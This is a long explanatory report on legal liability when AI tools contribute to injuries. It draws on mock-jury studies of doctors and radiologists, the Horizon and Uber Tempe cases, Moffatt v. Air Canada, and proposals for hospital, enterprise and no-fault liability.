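| AI recommended | Doctor gave | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
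| High dose | High dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| High dose | Standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Standard dose | High dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

In 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it, but only 4.55 if the AI had recommended the high dose. Following the AI raised a doctor's score by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. Standard care therefore protected doctors less than the scholars had predicted. In 2023, following the AI raised the score by only 0.42 points among American participants. Attitudes to AI may have changed, or the two samples may have differed in other ways.

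German courts usually rely on a court-appointed medical expert instead of a jury, so Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians. They were more lenient overall, but they too gave lower ratings to a doctor who rejected the AI's standard advice (5.31) than to one who accepted it (6.03).

These results complicate Elish's account. Participants judged a doctor who accepted AI advice that was wrong for the patient less harshly than one who rejected good advice. Users may therefore take less of the blame when they follow the machine's recommendation than when they reject it and are wrong.

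### Mock juries and the radiologist who disagrees

A team led by Michael Bernstein at Brown University studied that danger in an experiment published in NEJM AI in June 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 members of the public considered two lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over missed lung cancer. One version of each case involved no AI. In the others, an AI had either found the problem or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes.

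The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of each case. In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, compared with 50% when the AI also missed the bleed and 72.9% when the AI found it. In the lung-cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI found the cancer, again more than when the AI missed it.

Participants were more sympathetic to the radiologist when they knew how often the AI made mistakes. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third if participants knew how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan. Knowing the AI's error rate also made them more sympathetic to radiologists who had contradicted it. Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect".

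Radiologists who work with AI detection tools know that the tools can raise false alarms. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 12 of 65 respondents agreed that false alarms from their brain-bleed detector were rare enough to be acceptable. Suppose a tool flags 100 scans and 60 of them turn out to be clear. A radiologist who correctly dismisses all 60 false alarms but also dismisses one real bleed will face a jury only over the bleed. Unless someone tells the jurors about the 60 false alarms, the radiologist will seem to have ignored a reliable warning.

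The team's next experiment, published in Nature Health in March 2026, tested whether the way a radiologist uses AI affects blame. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 282 participants read about the same missed brain bleed, which the AI had flagged. When the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing that the AI had flagged it, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result, and missed the bleed both times, 74 of 140 (52.9%) sided with the patient, close to the share in the earlier study when no AI was used.

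A hospital can require either routine, so it has some control over how much blame its radiologists face. But the experiment measured blame, not accuracy. The only study Jackson and colleagues found on this question favored showing clinicians the AI's recommendation first. A hospital that required two readings might protect its radiologists from lawsuits without making patients any safer. Bettelheim also notes that radiologists may not have time for a second look.

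Fear of blame can also harm patients. Grayson Baird, who co-wrote both radiology studies, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that disagreeing with AI has become too risky for radiologists. They may order extra scans to protect themselves, leaving patients with the worry and expense.

### How far mock verdicts predict real ones

Researchers assigned participants to versions at random, so the differences between versions are good evidence that an AI's warning can damage a radiologist's defense. The percentages are not forecasts of real verdicts, because participants read a short summary alone, while real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate together. A defense expert would probably tell jurors about false alarms, which should help the radiologist. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial, although Tobia and colleagues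 point out that expectations about juries influence what settlements the parties will accept.

The experiments also simplified the dispute. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, which the parties to a real lawsuit often contest. Every case put a doctor on trial without the hospital or the developer. In the experiment on human attribution described earlier, people rated the user as less responsible when a developer appeared in the story, so jurors might blame a doctor less if the hospital were also a defendant, though none of these mock-jury studies tested that.

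### The Horizon prosecutions

Real prosecutions also depend on who holds the evidence. From 1999, the Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon in its branches across the UK. In this report's terms, Fujitsu, which supplied the software, was the developer, and the Post Office was the deployer. The frontline users were subpostmasters, who ran local branches under contract.

Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, sometimes showed shortfalls that subpostmasters could not explain. They could not inspect the software or all of the data behind the figures, and the Post Office treated the shortfalls as their debts. Some paid with their own savings. Others signed accounts they knew to be wrong because they saw no other way to keep the branch open, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting.

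Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, admitted false accounting but denied stealing about £74,000. Her defense repeatedly asked for more Horizon data. In 2010 a jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sentenced her, while she was pregnant, to 15 months in prison. In 1999 Parliament had repealed a rule that required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly. Courts therefore presumed that it was unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, which subpostmasters had little chance of doing.

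Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon evidence. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. In December 2019 the High Court ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs had caused shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's. It found that the Post Office had known of serious reliability problems with Horizon and had failed to disclose them properly. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

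Horizon was conventional software, not AI, and engineers could trace its errors. Its opacity came from a lack of access and disclosure, so the case is no guide to errors that nobody can explain. It does show what can happen when a deployer controls the evidence about a system and also accuses its users. Opaque AI could leave users worse off, because even full disclosure might not reveal why the system produced a particular figure.

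Blaming the users also helped to hide the faults. When a subpostmaster paid a shortfall, the accounts balanced and no longer showed the error. Many subpostmasters recalled helpline staff telling them that nobody else had the same problem. Each subpostmaster knew about only one branch, but the Post Office could have compared thousands.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had both developed and deployed the self-driving software. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

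Elish describes how attention settled on Vasquez. Within days, television stations were repeatedly showing video from inside the car, in which the driver looks down until just before the crash. Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Two months later, a preliminary federal report revealed that the software had failed to recognize Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber had also set the Volvo's built-in emergency braking to turn off whenever Uber's software was driving.

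The National Transportation Safety Board published its final findings in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The board named the driver's distraction by a cell phone as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately and done too little to keep drivers attentive. Uber had gone from two people in each test car to one, and rarely reviewed the recordings that would have shown drivers looking at their phones.

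Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez was partly at fault, because a safety driver can watch the road without understanding the software. But lapses in attention are predictable, and Uber had removed the second person who might have noticed this one. The criminal case addressed Vasquez's lapse but none of Uber's decisions. A lapse of a few seconds, recorded on video, is also simpler to prosecute than a series of staffing and design choices made by several people.

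### Reasons to keep blaming individuals

The Tempe case also supports keeping some individual blame. A safety driver who could never face punishment would have less reason to put the phone away, and Uber could not have watched every driver at every moment. Deterrence makes sense for lapses like this, which a person can easily avoid, but not for errors the person cannot detect.

Patients often want a particular person to answer for what happened. One patient in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said of AI-assisted decisions, "There has to be a physician behind it." Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because a machine cannot answer to society. A settlement from an organization may not meet this need, since it can come without an explanation.

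Blaming individuals also has drawbacks. Horizon shows that people who fear punishment may cover up a system's errors, and the radiology experiments suggest that doctors may follow AI advice they doubt. In *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, one health professional said that responsibility should lie with the hospital, since staff do not necessarily choose the AI they use. Another thought that insight, change and compensation mattered more than blame.

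The person who answers to the patient does not have to be the one who was on duty. In the prostate cancer study, the physicians accepted final responsibility but pointed out that they do not control how AI systems are designed or work. In the hospital case, the family could ask the manager who made the changes on the ward for an explanation, as long as the hospital had recorded who made those decisions.

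## Making the organization liable: how enterprise liability works

The patient in the hospital case will probably want compensation as well as an explanation. A nurse probably couldn't pay for years of kidney treatment, so the patient's lawyer would seek the money from the hospital. A deployer like the hospital can be held liable on several legal grounds, which differ mainly in whose mistake the patient has to prove.

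### Liability for staff and contractors

To hold the hospital vicariously liable, the patient must prove that an employee was negligent, that the negligence caused the injury, and that the employee was doing their job at the time. The hospital then pays even if its managers were careful. The rule is based on the employer's control over its staff. In the United States, it covers most hospital nurses, but many hospital doctors are independent contractors rather than employees.

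A patient injured by a contractor can sometimes sue the hospital under the doctrine of apparent authority. In *Popovich v. Allina Health System* (2020), Minnesota's Supreme Court allowed such a claim over emergency doctors who worked for an outside firm. The patient had to show that the hospital presented itself as a provider of emergency care and that the patient relied on the hospital, not on a particular doctor, to provide it. Some courts have required more, such as proof that the patient would have refused treatment if they had known the doctor was a contractor.

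Both routes fail if no employee or contractor was negligent, which is more likely when the AI is opaque. If a court accepts Selbst's argument that a user is not at fault for missing an undetectable error, there is no negligence by the user for which to hold the hospital liable. Treating the AI as an employee might not help either. Scott Schweikart, who writes on medical law and ethics, suggested in 2021 that a court might see a fully autonomous AI as outside the hospital's control, which would rule out vicarious liability.

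### The organization's own negligence

A hospital can also be negligent in its own right. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a college football player broke his leg, and the cast cut off the blood supply. Surgeons later had to amputate the leg below the knee. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the hospital, partly because the jury could find that it had too few trained nurses checking the leg.

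Similar reasoning applies to the ward. The patient would have to prove that a competent hospital would not have raised the alert threshold and cut the night shift without checking the effects, and that these decisions caused the kidney damage. The claim could succeed even if the nurse was blameless. A hospital may also be negligent if it chooses a tool without checking how well it performs, much as it may be negligent if it selects a doctor without checking their competence.

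Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, describes a similar invented case. A sepsis tool scans 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when it predicts a risk of at least 25%. It sends no alert for Mr. Park, whose existing illnesses and recent surgery gave him unusual vital signs, and he dies. Before the hospital bought the tool, nurses had screened every patient at the start of each shift, using observation and a simpler calculator. Mello asks whether the hospital should have told nurses to keep doing this, and what it told them about the tool's performance. A court can answer both questions from testimony and records, without examining the model.

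Causation is harder to prove. The hospital could argue that the tool catches more sepsis than the old calculator did, so Mr. Park might have died under the old routine too. Mello lists this among the obstacles for claimants, because where people do better with AI than alone, it is unclear that the patient would have escaped injury without it. Causation is easier to prove for the patient in the ward case, because the records show that the original threshold would have triggered an alert.

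The standard of care for hospitals could also be an obstacle. Courts have often compared a hospital with the average hospital, which is a low bar while few hospitals test their AI tools. In 2024, the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence American judges, adopted a stricter standard for malpractice. Mello notes that under this standard, customary practice may fall short of what the profession regards as competent. If courts judged hospital management in the same way, a hospital could not excuse an untested threshold by pointing out that other hospitals had not tested theirs.

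### A chatbot with no employee in between

When an AI system deals directly with the public, there may be no frontline user to blame. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. It replied that customers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page on the site correctly stated that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt flew and then applied for the discount, but Air Canada refused.

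In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was inaccurate, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, that relying on the statement was reasonable, and that doing so caused a loss. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of a website the airline was responsible for. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

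Opacity did not matter in *Moffatt*, because anyone could compare the chatbot's answer with the airline's written policy. A patient with a missed diagnosis has no such document to cite. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case leaves open how much testing would count as reasonable care, and a deployer with good test records might have won. The decision also does not bind other courts.

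### Full enterprise liability

Enterprise liability, which places the cost of injuries on the organization, is older than medical AI. In 1991 a study for the American Law Institute recommended that hospitals take over their doctors' malpractice liability. The Clinton administration considered a similar plan in 1993 and dropped it after doctors objected. Many of them feared that an organization that paid for their mistakes would also control how they practiced.

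Proposals differ on whether liability requires negligence. *Locating Liability for Medical AI* (Price and Cohen, 2023) proposes a version for hospitals that covers injuries caused by negligence. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* would make manufacturers and deployers bear the cost of all physical injuries from the use of AI systems, regardless of fault.

| Route to the hospital | What the patient must prove | Where opacity gets in the way |
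|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | An employee was negligent at work, and this caused the injury | The employee may have reasonably relied on an error that nobody could detect |
| Apparent authority | A contractor was negligent, and the patient looked to the hospital for care | The contractor may also have relied reasonably on the tool |
| The hospital's own negligence | The hospital chose, set up, staffed or monitored the system carelessly, and this caused the injury | Better management might not have changed this patient's outcome |
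| Enterprise liability for negligence | Negligence somewhere in the hospital's operations caused the injury | It may be unclear that anyone was negligent |
| No-fault enterprise liability | The injury arose from the use of the AI system | The illness might have caused the same harm |

Each version of enterprise liability spares the patient from having to prove something that opacity makes hard to prove. Under the negligence version, the patient doesn't have to show whether the nurse, a manager or a technician was at fault, and under the no-fault version, the patient doesn't have to show fault at all. In both cases, the patient must still show that the injury would not have happened anyway.

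### What courts have done so far

Few courts have ruled on injuries from medical AI, so lawyers look to cases about ordinary software. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reviewed 803 American court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, some of them outside health care.

One group of cases concerns software that manages care or resources. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the court upheld a claim that a badly designed screen had led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, patients alleged that the hospital had harmed them by failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. Because the software performed administrative functions, the patients could sue for ordinary negligence and avoid the special rules for medical malpractice.

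Other cases involve software that doctors consult before deciding. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), a heart-screening program classified a young adult with a family history of heart defects as normal, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the physicians proceed because they might have needed to scrutinize the result or reach the right answer themselves. It dismissed the negligence claim against the developer, partly because the license agreement left final decisions to physicians. Such a clause can move blame toward the user in court as well as in public opinion.

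The remaining group involves software inside medical devices. In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, someone incorrectly reprogrammed an infusion pump, which delivered a fatal dose of morphine. The claimants sued the physicians, a technician and the clinic. Claims against device makers often failed because the injured person could show that the software had malfunctioned but could not identify the design flaw.

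Throughout the review, claimants struggle unless they can show how and why an error occurred, which is especially difficult with AI. Mello and Guha also found that when a tool performs differently across groups of patients, it is harder to prove that a physician should have distrusted a particular output. Federal law also blocks injury suits in state courts over certain approved medical devices.

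Claims against deployers seem more likely to succeed when they concern something the organization visibly did or failed to do, such as updating a microscope or programming a pump. But 51 decisions are a small and unrepresentative sample, since most disputes settle and few of these cases involved AI. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, a legal outlook for 2026, reports that no clear framework has emerged for claims against AI developers. If those claims stay uncertain, claimants have more reason to pursue the hospital.

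### Reasons for placing the cost on the organization

The most direct reason to hold the hospital liable is that it could have changed the threshold, the display or the night staffing, and the nurse could not. The Cato Institute's *Making Hospitals Accountable* adds that organizations have better information and more resources than individuals, and are best placed to respond rationally to financial incentives.

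Organizations can also spread losses. An injury that costs $600,000 would ruin most families and most nurses. A hospital that treats 20,000 patients a year could cover it with $30 per patient, from its own funds or through insurance.

One argument for enterprise liability is that whoever benefits from an activity should, in fairness, pay for the harm it typically causes. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken Coast Guard sailor returning to his ship opened the valves of a floating dry dock and partly sank it. Nobody could have predicted that act, but the court made the government pay because accidents of this kind are a predictable result of keeping sailors on ships in dock. An AI tool's errors are similar, since a hospital that saves money by relying on the tool knows the tool will miss some patients.

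Economists put most weight on incentives. Suppose testing a new threshold costs $50,000 and would prevent a one-in-five chance of a $600,000 injury. The test is worth $120,000 in avoided harm, but a hospital that expects someone else to pay for the injury saves $50,000 by skipping it. A negligence rule corrects this only if a court can later tell that the hospital should have run the test. Under a no-fault rule, the hospital pays for the injury either way, so it has a reason to take every worthwhile precaution, including ones no judge would think to ask about. It also has a reason to stop using a tool whose harms outweigh its benefits, even if it uses the tool carefully.

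Logue limits the case for no-fault liability to situations that meet three conditions. First, the enterprise must be the party that can avoid the harm most cheaply, and it must respond to incentives. Second, consumers must be unlikely to respond to incentives, partly because their health and disability insurers do not charge them more for using risky AI products. Third, the remaining injuries must be scattered and insurable. Physical injuries usually meet this last condition because they happen to different people at different times, but losses from AI financial advice do not, because a market crash hits every customer at once. By the same test, some harms from advanced AI agents might be too large for any enterprise to insure or pay for.

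The limits of Logue's compensation scheme would matter outside medicine. If a caseworker's AI tool wrongly stopped a family's benefits, the scheme would not cover the loss because it is financial rather than a physical injury. The family would have to rely on the ordinary law described above or appeal the agency's decision.

### Price and Cohen's proposal for hospitals

Price and Cohen argue that medical AI systems suffer from contextual bias, meaning that they tend to perform differently in different places. A developer can test its tool in ten hospitals and still not know how it will perform in the eleventh. Traditional legal rules handle this poorly, because the tool may have no defect that a court can identify and the doctor may have done nothing wrong. Price and Cohen would therefore make hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries within the hospital system, which would give hospitals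 a reason to adapt each tool to their own patients and monitor how it performs.

They would shift liability from the hospital to the developer if the developer keeps secret the information the hospital needs to do this work, such as what kinds of patients supplied the training data. Developers would then have to either disclose that information or pay for the injuries that follow. The rule should also lead hospitals to ask for the information, since a hospital that never asked would find it hard to argue that anyone had withheld it.

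The condition addresses only opacity that comes from secrecy. A hospital doesn't need an explanation of each output to count the sepsis cases a tool misses, so it would usually remain liable even when nobody understands how the model works. This limit seems sensible because it ties liability to checks the hospital can perform.

Cases where both the company and the hospital were at fault would be harder. Suppose the company had hidden test results showing that its tool scored patients too low in small hospitals, and the hospital had separately raised the threshold without testing. Shifting all liability to the company would excuse the hospital's own carelessness. A narrower rule would shift liability only for injuries that the missing information would have helped the hospital prevent, but then the company and the hospital would argue about what the hospital would have done with that information.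 The patient should not have to wait for that dispute to be settled, so a court could order the hospital to pay and let it recover the money from the company.

Because the proposal covers only negligent injuries, patients would still receive nothing when everyone had taken reasonable care.

### How liability affects the decision to adopt AI

Placing more liability on hospitals could discourage them from buying tools that would help patients. Price and Cohen, writing with Sara Gerke, give an example in which doctors, hospitals and developers share liability equally for 150 injuries before AI, so each bears the cost of 50. AI then shifts the doctors' share to the hospital, because doctors can blame the system for errors that would once have been theirs. The hospital now bears two-thirds of the cost and the developer still one-third. Whether the hospital gains depends on how many injuries the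 AI prevents.

| Fall in injuries with AI | Total injuries | Hospital's share | Developers' share | Doctors' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 150 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 40% | 90 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| 50% | 75 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 60% | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 |

If injuries fall by 60%, the hospital pays for 40 injuries and is better off despite its larger share. If they fall by 40%, it pays for 60 and is worse off, although 60 fewer patients are injured. It breaks even at 50%, so a hospital that looked only at its liability would reject any tool that prevented fewer than half of all injuries, even though the patients and the other parties would gain.

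The reduction in injuries needed for the hospital to break even depends on how much its share of the cost rises. If its share rose from one-third to the whole cost, injuries would have to fall by two-thirds before the hospital gained. If it already bore the whole cost before buying the tool, any fall in injuries would save it money, and the tool's 40% reduction would cut its bill from 150 injuries to 90. The hospital in the example is discouraged from adopting AI because doing so increases its share. A liability rule that covered only injuries involving AI would therefore work like a tax on using it, which is a reason to apply enterprise liability to all care in a hospital, as Price and Cohen propose.

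The parties could also bargain. At 40%, developers and doctors together save the cost of 70 injuries while the hospital loses the cost of 10, so a developer could lower its price enough to make the purchase worthwhile for the hospital. The example leaves out the price of the tool and assumes that all injuries cost the same and that the parties pay for every one. Mello points out that few negligent injuries become claims, so a real hospital would save less than the table suggests.

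### Whether organizational liability reduces harm

Under the incentive argument, organizations will prevent more injuries when they have to pay for them. The best-known evidence comes from workers' compensation, the insurance for workplace injuries that most American states introduced between 1911 and 1920. Employers pay for injuries whoever was to blame, and workers give up most rights to sue. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1990 that American job fatality rates would be as much as a third higher without workers' compensation. A likely reason is that insurers base a large employer's premiums on its own injury record, so safer employers pay less.

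James Chelius had found that deaths from machinery fell after states replaced negligence lawsuits with workers' compensation, but in 1987 the economic historian Price Fishback found that fatal accident rates in coal mines rose after the same change. Miners worked in scattered underground rooms where supervisors rarely saw them, and owners paid them by the ton. Fishback argues that more generous compensation made miners more willing to take risks to dig faster, while closer supervision would have cost owners more than paying for the accidents.

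The contrast suggests that employer liability works best where the employer controls the source of danger. A factory owner can put a guard on a machine, and a hospital can change an alert threshold or restore a third nurse. A hospital has much less control over a doctor who privately consults a chatbot, which is closer to the situation in the mine. Opacity weakens part of the comparison with miners, because they could have prevented many accidents by working more slowly, whereas a nurse cannot catch an undetectable error by trying harder.

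Evidence from health care is less encouraging. A 2020 review in *JAMA* by Michelle Mello, Michael Frakes and colleagues covered 37 studies of malpractice liability and quality of care, most of which found no link between greater liability risk and better care. Of 20 studies that measured deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no association and five found limited evidence of one. In American military hospitals, where active-duty patients cannot sue, Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found that these patients' treatment cost about 5% less than that of patients who could sue, with no measurable harm to the active-duty patients' health. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black, however, found that preventable complications became more common after several states capped malpractice damages.

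None of these studies tested a move from individual to organizational liability. Most compared stronger and weaker versions of the existing system, in which insurers usually pay for doctors' mistakes and seldom adjust a doctor's premium much for one claim. Many hospitals insure themselves, so they would bear the cost directly and might respond more than doctors do. The workplace evidence makes that plausible, but the malpractice studies are a reason not to assume it. A hospital that pays for every AI injury may still do little if the claims arrive years later and go to a department that has no influence over software.

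### Joint liability for a common enterprise

Price and Cohen's proposal still requires someone to decide whether the hospital or the developer should pay. *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (Benny Chan, 2022) proposes avoiding that dispute by treating physicians, manufacturers and hospitals as a single enterprise that is strictly liable for injuries. *Navigating the Frontiers of MedTech* (Sundholm) also supports common enterprise liability, arguing that all three share the aim of treating patients with AI. Liability would be joint and several, so the patient could collect the full amount from any of them, and that party could then seek contributions from the others.

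Enterprise liability suits injuries whose cause nobody can trace. Sundholm argues that with older medical tools, investigators could usually tell an engineering defect from a clinician's mistake, but that opaque systems can make this impossible. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, similarly argue that AI agents' actions depend so heavily on their interaction with people that nobody can reliably separate the human and machine contributions. They recommend replacing the search for a cause with strict or no-fault schemes for enterprises or whole sectors.

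However, sharing the cost of a loss can weaken each party's reason to be careful. Suppose three parties each pay a third of a $300,000 loss, and one of them could prevent it by spending $150,000. Prevention is worthwhile overall, but that party would spend $150,000 to save only $100,000 of its own money. The parties could agree to share the cost of prevention, but only if they knew in advance who could prevent what, which is hard to know when the system is opaque.

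Joint liability also keeps physicians among the defendants. They could owe the full amount for an error they had no way to detect, especially if a small developer had gone out of business. Enterprise liability for hospitals protects frontline users better and gives the patient one obvious party to sue. Common enterprise liability is better when the developer is much richer than the deployer, as when a small clinic buys a tool from a large technology company.

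### No-fault compensation

A no-fault scheme would pay patients without requiring proof of negligence. Logue proposes a federal law modeled on workers' compensation. Officials would decide claims and pay benefits according to a fixed schedule, and injured people would lose the right to sue under state law for the harms the law covered. AI enterprises would bear the cost.

In *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, Sie objects to strict enterprise liability on principle. Sie argues that tort law exists so that people can hold those who wronged them to account. On this view, if a patient cannot show that anyone breached a duty, no one has committed a tort, and making an organization pay anyway confuses misfortune with wrongdoing. Sie accepts that this is harsh and recommends a compensation program like the US one for vaccine injuries.

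The objection has some force against judges who might stretch negligence law to reach a sympathetic result, but less against a legislature, which can create a duty to pay without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, as workers' compensation did. Logue and Sie both want patients to receive money without proving fault, but they disagree about deterrence. Logue wants the cost to push AI enterprises toward safety, while Sie does not want liability to discourage organizations from developing and using AI.

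A hospital's incentive to prevent injuries would therefore depend heavily on how the scheme is funded. A flat tax on each dose pays for the vaccine program, so a manufacturer's contribution does not rise when its vaccine causes more injuries. A flat charge on medical AI would likewise not discourage the hospital from raising its threshold to 70. Charging more to hospitals with worse injury records would restore that incentive, as it does in workers' compensation, but small hospitals have too few injuries for their records to be a reliable measure of safety.

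Officials would still have to decide which injuries the AI caused. The vaccine program simplifies this by presuming that a vaccine caused any injury on a set list if it appears within a set time. One list works everywhere because vaccines are standard products, but an AI tool's errors vary between hospitals and software versions. A patient with sepsis might also have lost kidney function even with prompt treatment.

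### The AMA's proposals

In its framework of October 29, 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, gives physicians, developers and healthcare organizations distinct responsibilities and argues that patients are safe only if each answers for its own part, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses, the contract terms through which AI companies can pass their legal costs to customers.

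Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the AMA went further in November, calling for state and federal laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors that required the use of a specific product would be responsible for harmful errors. AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance data.

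The AMA represents physicians, whom its proposals would protect, and its principles from before 2026 already committed it to seeking limits on their liability. Hospitals and device makers have interests too. According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor AI systems because opacity makes flaws hard to find. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes new monitoring duties that ignore a product's actual risk. Hospitals cannot see inside a model, but they hold the patient records that anyone would need to measure its errors.

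The AMA is self-interested, but it is still right to place liability for required use on whoever controls that decision, since a physician who has to use a tool did not choose its risks. But a hospital could easily avoid a formal requirement. The hospital in the ward case never ordered nurses to rely on alerts, but it cut the night shift on the assumption that they would, which left them little choice. The legal test should therefore cover whether the hospital's staffing and routines depended on the tool, as well as whether there was a written order.

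A badly drafted liability shield for physicians could also harm patients. A law stating that the physician did nothing wrong would remove the wrong on which the hospital's vicarious liability depends. Unless the same law made the hospital or developer directly liable, patients would have one fewer defendant to sue. A law that only exempted physicians from paying damages could leave the hospital's liability in place.

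### Injuries that nobody can prove

All these proposals assume that injuries from AI will lead to claims, but opacity may prevent that. When researchers matched the 1984 records of New York hospital patients with malpractice claims, they found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence had sued. A patient may never learn that an AI tool contributed to an injury, and a lawyer may turn down a case that needs expensive experts to establish the cause.

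An opaque tool could then be cheaper for a hospital than a transparent one with the same error rate, because its errors lead to fewer successful lawsuits. This could also affect safety. Mello and Guha advise hospitals to match the monitoring of each tool to its liability risk, and one of their four measures of that risk is how likely an injured patient is to win compensation. This makes sense for managing legal costs, but a hospital that followed that measure alone would monitor a tool less closely because the patients it injured could not prove their cases.

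The evidence available to the patient depends partly on the defendants' own choices. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Alex Chan, 2026) finds that the best liability rule for AI that acts as a doctor depends on what the medical record can show. If the record separates the AI's errors from the natural course of the disease and from the patient's failure to follow advice, making the supplier pay for the AI's errors works well. If the record is too coarse for that, the same payments also protect patients from the results of their own carelessness. Chan warns that developers can design the record as well as the treatment advice, and so limit their future liability.

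The ward case shows how easily this could happen. The patient's claim depends on a log showing that the score reached 64. If the tool had stored only the alerts it sent, it would have no record of a patient who came close to the threshold, and the hospital could say that nobody knew what the score had been. A court could respond by presuming that the missing score would have supported the patient, which would give the hospital a reason to buy a tool that keeps full logs. The EU's new product liability rules use similar presumptions.

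Better logs will not help when the cause is uncertain even in principle. Suppose a hospital's old routine missed 20 cases of sepsis a year, and a careless change to an AI tool raises that to 30. The change caused ten of the missed cases, but nobody can tell which ten, so each of the 30 patients has a one-in-three chance of being among them. Civil courts normally require a probability above one-half, so all 30 would lose their claims and the hospital would pay nothing.

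Courts could instead award each patient a third of the damages. The hospital would pay the equivalent of full damages for ten injuries, which is the harm it caused, although 20 patients would receive money for injuries they would have suffered anyway. Many American states already allow a version of this when a doctor's negligence reduces a patient's chance of recovery. For AI tools, courts would need error rates from before and after the change, and usually only the hospital can supply them. Courts would therefore also need a way to penalize hospitals that do not count their errors, because otherwise hospitals could avoid liability by not counting.

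## How hospitals vet AI tools as they vet doctors

Liability gives hospitals only an uneven incentive to test their AI tools, but some hospitals now put these tools through a version of credentialing, the process they have long used to decide which doctors may treat patients. Before a new surgeon operates, the hospital verifies the surgeon's training and record and lists the procedures the surgeon may perform. A colleague watches the first few operations, and the hospital reviews the surgeon's work every two or three years.

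### How hospitals became answerable for their doctors

For much of the twentieth century, American hospitals could argue that they provided only beds and nurses, while doctors provided the treatment. Many hospitals were also charities, which courts protected from most lawsuits. The Supreme Court of Illinois rejected both defenses in *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the case of a football player who lost a leg. The hospital had argued that because only a licensed person can practice medicine, it could not overrule a doctor and its only duty was to choose its doctors carefully. The court held that the jury could find the hospital negligent for never reviewing the doctor's work or requiring him to consult a specialist.

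The hospital also argued that it had followed the usual practice of hospitals in the area. The court accepted usual practice as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof, quoting an earlier judge's remark that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. It treated accreditation standards the same way. An American jury could therefore take current guidance on AI as evidence of what a hospital should have done, even if most hospitals do not yet follow it.

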